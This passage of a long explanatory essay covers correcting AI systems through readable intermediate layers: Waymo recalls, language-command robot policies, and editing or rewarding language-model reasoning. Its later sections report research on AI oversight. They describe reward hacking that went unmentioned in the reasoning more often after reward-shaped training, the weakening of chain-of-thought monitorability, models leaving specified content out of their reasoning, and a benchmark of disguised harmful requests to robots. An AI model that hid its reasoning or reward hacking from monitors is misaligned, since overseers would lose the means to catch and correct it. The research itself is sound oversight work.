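calculated for each software version and each cause. NHTSA had asked for most of what this needs. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December 2025, it requested the number of times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, the software version in each incident and any part played by remote assistance. It also wanted a description of every relevant design change since March 2020, and to know whether Waymo could swap the changed component for an earlier version.

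A regulator can use a named layer to investigate why a car behaved as it did. In the same letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for video with the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users drawn in. Where this didn't explain the behaviour, NHTSA wanted views of other perception or planning elements that had influenced the decision. A company with a single network from pixels to steering would find such a request hard to answer. Waymo can produce these views, but the driving research showed that a picture of what a system predicted doesn't prove that the planner relied on the prediction.

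### Floods and freeways

Waymo made its fastest repair of 2026 without changing the driving model. On 20 April an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove into it. That same day Waymo stopped its cars from driving where and when there was a high risk of flooding on faster roads, "via weather-related operational controls and changes to the maps", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

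The map and the weather limits are also human-specified representations, although they describe where the service may run rather than what a car detects. People can edit them in hours and know roughly what will happen, because cars will stay off the listed roads. But the restriction doesn't help a car that meets deep water elsewhere, and it makes the service worse on days when the listed roads are dry.

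Construction zones on freeways were much harder. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day.

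Waymo attributes the events in California to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first fault can occur even when the car detects the cones and requires a change to how the software makes decisions, while the second requires better perception. Look could separate some such cases in UniAD by giving the same perception output to another planner. Waymo may well have done something similar internally, but outsiders can't tell from "and/or" which fault occurred, or whether both did.

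Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

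The fault returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's vehicles had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. On 10 November, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

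California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted freeway driving across the country. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. When Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes, it had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure.

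The other recall concerned people who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Both problems were in the same fleet, with the same architecture and engineers, so the named layer can't be the reason one had a software remedy within weeks while the other came back after two attempts. Closed lanes may vary more, since crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles differently at every site, and a repair that works on the recorded cases may not generalise to the next one.

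### Comparing the two companies

The public record doesn't show whether Waymo can repair faults more easily than Tesla. Nor are the two a clean comparison between a system with a named layer and an end-to-end one, because Waymo also trains its parts together and relies on new training examples. Neither company routinely publishes which component it changed. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field on the recall form empty in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones. The school-bus filing explains the cause elsewhere, including the changed predictions, but doesn't identify the component that was corrected.

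The companies differ in many other ways that affect repairs. Tesla sells its cars to people who can use the driving system on almost any road but must supervise it. Waymo owns its cars and runs them without drivers in areas it has mapped, so it can withdraw its whole fleet from freeways. It also has remote assistants who can advise the cars, and it uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. Many of the reports of faults in Tesla's cars came from owners and crashes, while many of those about Waymo's came from cameras on school buses.

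A low crash rate doesn't show that a car is easy to correct either. Waymo says its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, which is important for deciding whether they should be on the road. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour in its 2025 recall or from the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. A company that watched only its crash rate would have had no reason to repair either fault and no way to tell whether a repair had worked.

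## Robots: plans and commands in language or code

A person who sees a robot arm make a mistake can say what it should do instead. Whether the arm then does it depends on the layer between the task, such as "pick up the cup", and the motor commands. Engineers have used three kinds of layer: a symbolic plan or program, a short command in ordinary language, and a vector of learned numbers with no human-assigned meaning.

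### One fault in three designs

Suppose a gripper reaches 3 cm too far to the left and closes beside a cup.

In *Code as Policies* (2022), robotics researchers at Google had a language model write robot plans in Python. The program reads the output of an object detector and calls ready-made movement functions, filling in the numbers. If it sends the gripper to "the cup's position minus 3 cm", a person can delete "minus 3 cm", and the correction holds whenever the program runs. But if the code is right and the camera is slightly misaligned, adding "plus 3 cm" would be the kind of compensating patch that Sculley and colleagues warn about. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) calls the link between code and the physical world the central bottleneck, because programs are discrete and symbolic while movement is continuous and depends on calibration and contact. Developers still use editable plans.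 *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes Code-BT, which converts generated programs into behaviour trees (branching plans of conditions and actions), and NormCode, which keeps the control logic open to inspection.

With a language layer, a model takes in camera images and writes a phrase such as "move arm left". The same model or another then turns the phrase and the images into movement. A person can replace the phrase with "move arm right" without working out a distance. They do have to trust the robot to choose a sensible one.

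The third design is harder to correct. In Figure's *Helix*, a 2025 system for humanoid robots, a vision-language model passes a learned vector to a controller that sets the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. The vector may well encode how far left to reach, but nobody knows which of its numbers to change, or by how much. The controller also receives the camera images directly, so changing the vector might not be enough. A person can reword the original instruction or train the system on more examples. An engineer could also try to find a direction in the vector that represents "left", as Laguna and colleagues did for concepts in image classifiers, but this would require labelled examples and tests on a real robot. *GR00T N1* (2025), an open model for humanoids, is similarly divided into a vision-language module and one that generates movement.

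### RT-H: a phrase before every movement

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, tested a language layer at Google DeepMind and Stanford. Their policy, the model that chooses the robot's movements, has 55 billion parameters and answers two questions at each step. Given the image and the task, it first names the skill to perform, such as "move arm forward". Given the image, the task and that phrase, it then outputs a small change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. With x for the image and task, c for the phrase and y for the movement,

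p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c).

The movement depends on x as well as c, so information bypasses the named layer. This would be a defect in a concept bottleneck model, but a robot needs x because the words "move arm left" don't specify where the cup is.

Human labellers were inconsistent and sometimes misjudged directions because of the camera angle, so Belkhale and colleagues instead wrote a program that derives phrases from the robot's recorded movements. The program ignores small changes and names the largest ones. It produced more than 2,500 phrases, such as "move arm up and right".

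Each phrase covers a wide range of movements. In steps labelled "move arm left", the average leftward movement was 8.2 on the model's scale, with a standard deviation of 6.3, and the arm also turned and dropped by varying amounts. Belkhale and colleagues tried giving each phrase one fixed movement, but for many phrases no single movement worked safely and efficiently.

The phrase layer made the robot more capable. Across eight difficult kitchen tasks, with ten trials each, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for RT-2, a similar policy that goes straight from task to movement. When Belkhale and colleagues replaced the phrases with arbitrary numbers, performance dropped sharply. They attribute this to the structure of language, since "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share words and most of their meaning, a similarity that arbitrary numbers don't reflect. The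 second question would have doubled the computing time per step, so they had the model predict each phrase one step ahead.

They also measured how much a correct phrase improves the predicted movement. On recorded data, the average squared error was 23.6 with the model's own phrases and 17.8 with the true ones. The difference, 5.8, is what Laguna and colleagues would call the layer's intervenability. This figure probably overstates the benefit of correct phrases, because the program had computed the true phrases from the same movements the model was predicting.

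### Correcting RT-H and retraining it

To correct RT-H during a task, the operator presses a key and types a phrase, or uses a shortcut for a common one. A microphone would also work. The system can display the phrase it was about to follow, so the operator can see whether the robot has chosen the wrong phrase or is carrying out the right one badly. At regular intervals, the operator can keep the correction, change it or hand back control. For the misplaced gripper, the operator would enter "move arm right" and hand back control when the gripper is over the cup. With such help, the robot succeeded almost every time.

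These corrections are overrides. To turn them into a standing patch, Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful corrected attempts for each task, 240 in all. They retrained the model on the choice of phrase only, since it could already carry the phrases out, and mixed in the original 100,000 demonstrations.

For comparison, they corrected RT-2 with new demonstrations. An operator using virtual-reality equipment took over the arm whenever it was failing, again for 30 successful attempts per task. A third version learned from both RT-H's corrected phrases and the movements that followed them. The table shows average success without human help.

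| Policy and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, corrected phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H, corrected phrases and resulting movements | 40% | 49% |
| RT-2, movements by remote control | 25% | 13% |

Remote-control corrections made RT-2 worse. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that 30 attempts and a single round of correction were too few, and that the operators' movements differed too much from those in the original training. RT-H produced every movement itself during the spoken-style corrections, so it had less unfamiliar material to learn. But some of its movements were poor examples, which may be why also training on these movements reduced the gain from 23 points to 9.

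The two policies started at different levels and had different faults to correct, and eighty trials is a small sample. The comparison supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, with a few dozen attempts per task, corrected phrases were much easier to learn from than corrected movements. Several rounds with more demonstrations might have helped RT-2.

The effects of the corrections were mostly local. The retrained model's error on other recorded data stayed stable, but RT-H became worse at one of the eight tasks, putting an oatmeal packet in a bowl. It often grasped the packet and then got stuck repeating "close gripper", possibly because the corrections contained that phrase too often. Because the phrase was readable, the researchers could see what was wrong and propose adding "move arm up" as a follow-up correction.

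### Yell At Your Robot

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used richer commands for longer tasks. Their two-armed robot packed three objects into a small resealable bag, filled a bag with trail mix, and wiped gummy sweets off a plate. One policy chose a command about every four seconds, and another turned the command and the camera images into joint positions.

A person who saw a mistake said "stop" and then gave a command, such as "move to the left" or "use the sponge to open the bag wider". The command went directly to the second policy, replacing the first policy's choice. The program saved each command with the images, and included those from the two seconds before the interruption to allow for human reaction time. After each round of corrections, Shi and colleagues retrained the first policy on the saved commands and left the second unchanged. The people who gave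 the feedback had no background in computer science or robotics research.

The next table shows success at each stage of each task, such as packing one, two and three objects, and the range of improvement across stages, in percentage points. For the plate, the second figure is the share of sweets removed. Each result comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Before | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining | Saved corrections |
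|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25–50 | 20–45 | 2,028 |
| Trail mix | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30–45 | 15–20 | 292 |
| Plate cleaning | 85%, 60% | 15–25 | 15–25 | 348 |

The retrained policy began to issue corrective commands without help, such as to open the gripper wider before a second attempt or to wiggle an object caught on the bag. It had rarely done this before, although its original training data contained such corrections.

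A symbolic plan with no conditions did badly on the same robot. When Shi and colleagues replaced the first policy with the best fixed sequence of commands they had observed, the success rate was up to 30 points lower than with the uncorrected policy. The sequence continued even when a step had failed. An engineer could add a check after each step, but would have to anticipate what might go wrong.

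The spoken corrections required far less data than the original demonstrations. For trail mix, the original training data consisted of 317 demonstrations of about a minute each, or more than five hours in total. The 292 corrections, at four seconds each, add up to about 20 minutes, though this leaves out the time someone spent watching the robot when it needed no correction. Across the three tasks, the number of saved corrections was 4% to 11% of the number of segments in the original data.

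The corrections took little effort partly because operators had already done the laborious work. While developing the system, they watched early versions fail and noted what they wished they could tell the robot. They then recorded themselves steering the robot through those adjustments and describing them aloud. The second policy could later follow "move to the left" because it had learned from demonstrations of that movement.

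### Hi Robot: from an objection to a command

Both of these systems require the person to know what the robot should do next, but people often object without saying what that is. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, puts a vision-language model between the person and the commands. The model takes in the request, any objection and the current images, and writes a command for the movement policy. It runs once a second, and immediately when someone speaks. When a user said "that's not trash" about a bowl, the robot put the bowl back down. For the misplaced gripper, a user might say "you'll keep missing it like that", and the model would have to use the images to write a command like "move the right arm to the right".

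Recordings of people objecting to what a robot is doing are scarce, so Shi and colleagues generated synthetic examples. They cut demonstrations into segments of one to three seconds, each with a label such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A separate model then generated a request or interjection that could have led to each label, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" A model trained without these examples ignored objections and put forbidden ingredients in sandwiches.

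The team tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and picking groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command suited the request and the scene. On this measure, Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than that of GPT-4o in the same role. GPT-4o had a list of commands the movement policy could follow, but it sometimes wrote nonsense such as "pick up bermuda triangle". A movement policy with no model above it didn't react to objections.

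When a human expert wrote the commands instead, the movement policy carried them out almost flawlessly. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from choosing the wrong command, which a person can read and correct.

The extra model can also misunderstand an objection, a risk that *Yell At Your Robot* avoids by sending the person's words directly to the movement policy. Shi and colleagues didn't retrain Hi Robot on its users' objections, so there are no success rates from before and after retraining to compare with those of the other two systems. An objection changes what the robot does in the current task, and the user may have to repeat it the next day.

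### Faults that words can't fix

A command helps only if the movement policy executes it precisely enough. Belkhale and colleagues describe an operator who says "move arm left" to bring the gripper over a bowl, but the arm overshoots. The operator can then say "move arm right", but going back and forth may take longer than steering the arm by remote control. The researchers rarely saw this problem on familiar tasks but expect it more often on unfamiliar ones.

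In the bag-packing task, one object fitted through the opening with about 2 mm to spare. Even with a person choosing the commands, the robot was far from perfect and not much better than the retrained system on its own. Shi, Hu and their co-authors conclude that further progress requires a better movement policy. A system also may not follow a correction. The driving models, for example, drove much the same way after their written reasons were edited.

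The vocabulary also limits what a person can tell the robot. RT-H often followed phrases that were unusual for the task, but all its phrases describe directions, turns, and opening or closing the gripper, so a person who wants it to hold a bowl by the rim has to translate that into a series of small movements. The first policy in *Yell At Your Robot* can choose only from commands in its training data, which had 1,054 different commands for packing bags but 33 for cleaning plates. According to Belkhale and colleagues, a larger vocabulary of more detailed phrases gives the movement step more guidance, but the phrases are harder for the model to predict.

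Some faults of force and timing have no corresponding phrase. RT-H's labels come from changes in position, so they can't describe what went wrong when a gripper reaches the right place and then crushes a paper cup. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that phrases could include speed, as in "move arm forward slowly", but that wouldn't help with a gripper that closes a fifth of a second too early, because nobody could speak in time to correct it. For such faults, engineers still need new demonstrations or practice in which the robot learns from its own successes and failures.

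### The layers in robot models of 2026

Physical Intelligence kept the language commands in its newer model and added other kinds of input. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a policy with about five billion parameters. Its prompt can contain the overall task ("peel vegetables"), the next step ("pick up the peeler"), pictures of the desired result, and settings for speed and quality. The team randomly left out parts of the prompt during training, so the robot can work with whichever parts it receives. A person or another model can supply the next step.

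A separate image model draws what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. These pictures can show details that the written steps leave out, such as how to grasp the handle when the step is "open the fridge door". A picture could also show the gripper's fingers on both sides of the cup, which is more precise than "move arm right". But a picture is harder for a person to edit than a phrase, and the model draws a new one at least every four seconds, so it would be easier to change the written step and let the image model redraw the scene.

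The speed setting gives people some control over an attempt's overall timing. It specifies the total length, rounded to a multiple of 500 steps, and 500 steps take ten seconds on most of the company's robots. An operator can ask for a faster attempt but can't use the setting to make the gripper close slightly later.

Ai and colleagues also turn spoken corrections into lasting fixes, much as *Yell At Your Robot* did. A person talks the robot through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team then trains a model on the saved instructions, and that model guides the robot in the person's place.

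The wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether a robot succeeds. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi said that the robot in an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% of the time after about half an hour spent refining the explanation. This repair needed no new demonstrations, but the researchers apparently found the wording by trial and error, like the customers who respell names for a speech synthesiser.

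Google divides the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the newer one on 10 November. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a planning model tracked the overall workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in the order the line needed, with 96% success, though Google did not disclose the number of attempts. If the robot took the brackets in the wrong order, the workflow would be the natural place to correct it. If its hand closed 3 cm to the left of a bracket, the repair would depend on how well the movement model follows fine-grained commands, which a success rate on a fixed task doesn't measure.

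A robot that accepts corrections in ordinary language may also accept dangerous instructions. With the new model, Google released a test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model from July, resisted 82% of them, and the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, 凤凰网 reports. Anyone within earshot can try to give a robot a spoken command, whereas editing a pronunciation dictionary or a robot's program requires access to the software.

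## Language models: editing the written reasoning

The robot policy RT-H writes a phrase before each movement, and an operator can replace the phrase. Reasoning models seem to offer the same opportunity. These language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If such a model applies a discount twice while working out a restaurant bill, a person can find the line with the mistake and rewrite it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example of a model that produces a chain of thought.

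Anyone who can follow the argument in a chain of thought can write a correction, while correcting a phoneme string takes specialist knowledge. But nobody has specified what each step in a chain of thought must do. The third entry in a phoneme string always stands for the third sound of the word, whereas the third sentence of a chain of thought may state a fact, repeat the question or try an idea that the model later drops.

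This follows from how developers train the models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common method, in which a model first learns to imitate long worked examples and then undergoes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the second stage, a program typically checks the final answer, so a solution with a wrong step can still earn the full reward. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this kind of training let models "form their own chains of thought".

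A reasoning model computes an answer y = f(c, x) from the question x and the written steps c = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). It rereads the question when it writes the answer, so it may work the answer out again without using the steps. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether editing one step changes the answer.

### Two edits to a calculation

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) described the standard test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They let a model reason about a question, had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and deleted everything after that sentence. The first model then continued from the altered sentence to a new answer, which they compared with the original one.

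One of their questions asks what share of all "Huhulians" own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. The edit changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning but not in the question. The model followed the edited line, calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, and found that 6% wasn't among the choices. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.

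An edit can also leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a model has to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. It adds them in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, which total 492. Someone then changes the 79 to 89. A model that follows the edit will write 502. Another might write "181 + 140 + 89 + 92 = 492", which is a false equation but gives the right answer. That model has silently repaired the error, either by adding the original numbers again or by using a total it had computed before it wrote the pair sums.

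A silent repair is welcome when the edit was a mistake, but less so when the edit was a person's correction. Suppose the 16 in the question is a typing error for 26, and the person fixes only the line with the pairs. A model that relies on the question will discard the correction and go back to 492.

### How often an inserted mistake changed the answer

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, ran the test on an assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. The score in the table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions where the mistake could go. (They call it the area over the curve.)

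| Questions | Score for inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
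| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Mistakes in the written reasoning changed answers most often in algebra, where the model did badly without its steps. On the easier science questions, it was right 96% of the time with or without them, and a false sentence rarely changed the answer. In logic, though, reasoning hardly improved accuracy, yet mistakes changed many answers. As with concept bottleneck models, accuracy doesn't show whether corrections will work.

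These scores are rough. The model generated the rest of its reasoning again after each edit, so some answers would have changed by chance, and up to a fifth of the inserted sentences may not have been plausible mistakes.

Larger models seemed to depend less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on addition problems of controlled difficulty, the written steps made less difference as the model grew and as the sums became easier.

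Later experiments on reasoning models complicate this. In *How Well do Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted rambling, irrelevant or misleading passages into the models' reasoning. When asked, the models could usually identify such a passage as unhelpful. But when it was in their own reasoning, they tended to continue from it, and their accuracy dropped. Larger models were sometimes worse at recovering from short irrelevant passages. So the text can still steer a model trained to reason at length, but these results don't show that the model would make good use of a corrected passage.

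Where an edit is made in the reasoning probably matters too. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) tested ways to stop a model's reasoning once its answer has settled, and found that this saved steps without making the remaining reasoning much less faithful. Rewriting a step after that point may have little effect.

None of these tests quite matches what a person with a faulty answer needs to know. For that, one would start from problems the model got wrong, correct the first wrong step, and compute

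gain = P(right answer after correcting the step) − P(right answer after rewriting from the same place without a correction).

The second term is needed because a model will sometimes succeed simply by trying again. A fair test would also include corrections the model couldn't have inferred, such as a price that has changed since its training.

### Making the answer depend on the steps

If the problem is that the model can go back to the question, one remedy is to restrict what it sees. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), had a model split a question into sub-questions and answer each one separately, without seeing the original question, before a final step combined the answers. On every set of questions they tried, inserted errors changed the final answer more often with this method than with an ordinary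 chain of thought. When the model split the question but answered everything in one text, the effect of inserted errors fell between the other two.

Another remedy is to have the model write a program and let a computer run it. Lanham and colleagues mention one such method, by Lyu and others. If the program contains 0.24 × 0.30 and a person changes the first number to 0.20, the output has to be 6%, because the interpreter does not receive the question, just as the retinal system's second network did not receive the scan. The method works only for questions that someone can express as a program, and the model can still write the wrong program.

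All these edits are overrides, so the next user who asks the same question may get the same mistake. For a lasting correction, a person might try a standing instruction about how to reason, such as "convert everything to metres first". In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about the form of their reasoning. Larger models did somewhat better, but further training and longer reasoning made them worse. This makes lasting corrections harder, but OpenAI welcomed it because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it from people checking for concealment. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that more recent models are better at leaving out specified content but have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

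### Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers

Developers can also correct how a model reasons by rewarding good steps in training. A process reward scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The step scores come from a person or from a second model trained on human scores.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school arithmetic problems. Both methods produced about the same share of wrong final answers, and feedback on answers required less labelling, but the methods differed in how often the reasoning contained errors. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with reasoning errors fell from 14.0% for the best earlier system to 3.4% for their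 best system. They achieved this with either feedback on steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate that feedback.

For harder mathematics, marks for steps improved the answers too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps and trained a model to estimate the probability that a step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities,

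score = p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(sₙ).

A solution whose three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.16, their product, and the third step is the one to inspect. When the program picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, 78.2% of its picks were right, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The marks thus helped to choose among finished solutions and showed where a bad one went wrong, which a person needs to know first to correct it.

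However, a step can be correct without the answer depending on it, so this training may improve the text without making edits to it more effective. The training also hasn't become standard. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists step-level rewards among the methods that didn't work for DeepSeek's reasoning model. It reports that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that their correctness is hard to judge automatically, and that models learn to exploit an imperfect judge. The lack of a specification for what a step must do therefore hinders training as well as editing.

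Rewards that depend on the written reasoning can make faults harder to find. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The card reports how often the reasoning mentioned reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% rarer. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. Someone reading the reasoning after the first kind of training would more often find no faulty line to correct.

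Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't require judging the reasoning steps. It favours reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's own output. Researchers also use mutual information to measure leakage in concept bottleneck models. Bakker and Anwar tried the reward on three models whose reasoning other training had made less revealing, and all three improved. In models without such damage, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

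High mutual information between the written reasoning and the output doesn't guarantee that an edit works. The driving model AutoVLA's written reasons predicted the car's direction well, yet negating them barely changed its path. To reward a model for following corrections, developers would have to change a reasoning step during training and check that the answer changes accordingly.

### Hard problems without written steps

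Editing the steps works only if the model writes them out and needs them to reach its answer. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that oversight relies on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

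One of these properties is that models need written steps for hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student an estimated 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was an estimated 6 minutes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with rows of dots to see whether it could use the extra computation without words, and accuracy didn't rise.

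The ability seems to come largely from pretraining, the first stage, in which a network learns to predict text. Developers measure progress there by log-perplexity,

−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

the average penalty for the probability that the network gave to each next piece of text, w. A perplexity of 4 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. They conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning, although they call their measures imperfect proxies. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought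 monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same correlation and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures.

Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If the link between pretraining loss and unwritten reasoning holds, the range of problems that models can solve without visible steps should be growing quickly.

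A model that can answer without writing out its steps may still use them when it does write them, as the logic questions showed for the 2023 model. But a person who edits a step can't tell from the text whether the model used the written steps or reached its answer another way. Sometimes the model won't write any steps to edit. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this wasn't intentional.

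### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some researchers deliberately remove the written reasoning. An ordinary language model computes a long vector of numbers, h, uses it to choose one token, and takes that token as its next input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice can carry at most about 17 bits of information, far less than h contains. A model that reasons in hidden vectors takes h itself as the next input and produces words only for the answer.

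In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained GPT-2, a small older model, to reason with vectors instead of written steps. They began with written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time during training. On logic puzzles that require a search through many invented categories, accuracy was 97.0% with vectors and 77.5% with written steps, and the model produced 14 tokens and vectors per puzzle instead of 49. On school arithmetic, accuracy was 34.1% with vectors, 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with no steps. Hao and colleagues think vectors did better on the logic puzzles because one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written sentence states only one.

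Looped models still write their reasoning as text, but they do more computation between one word and the next by passing the vector through the same layers several times. According to draganover, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra is built this way. Mills notes that OpenAI disputes The Information's report that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent, and denies that the model's thinking has moved into a hidden layer.

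In one of Hao and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the model has to find the weekly distance of someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The first hidden vector most resembled the tokens 180 and 9. Both are sensible first results, since 3 × 60 = 180 and 3 × 3 = 9, and either leads to 540, so a person can sometimes read part of a hidden step. But if the vector had resembled 190 instead, typing "180" would not have repaired it, because the network is trained to take a blend of possibilities at that point and, as with the learned vector in Figure's *Helix*, nobody knows which of the vector's numbers to change.

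## Language models: named concepts and edits to weights

A person can't correct a hidden vector by hand because nobody has said what its numbers mean. Some researchers train language models with a layer of named concepts, so that some of the numbers have meanings. Others look for concepts inside a trained model and name them, or change the weights that hold a single fact. All of these methods compete with repairs that chatbot operators can already make.

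### Four ordinary repairs

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells customers that they have 30 days to return goods, although the shop has cut this to 14, and recommends the extended warranty in nearly every reply. The shop can add a line about each fault to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. It can also correct the returns policy in a collection of documents and use retrieval, in which a program searches the collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. An output filter can block any reply that mentions 30 days. The shop can also train the model further on examples of good replies.

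Retrieval is the closest of these to the pronunciation dictionary. The answer is y = f(x, T), where T is the collection of documents, and the shop can edit T without changing the weights. But the search may miss the right passage, and the model may repeat what it learned in training even when given the passage. A filter works regardless of what the model has learned, but it doesn't supply the right answer, and a crude one would also block "you bought this 30 days ago".

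### Training a model on named concepts

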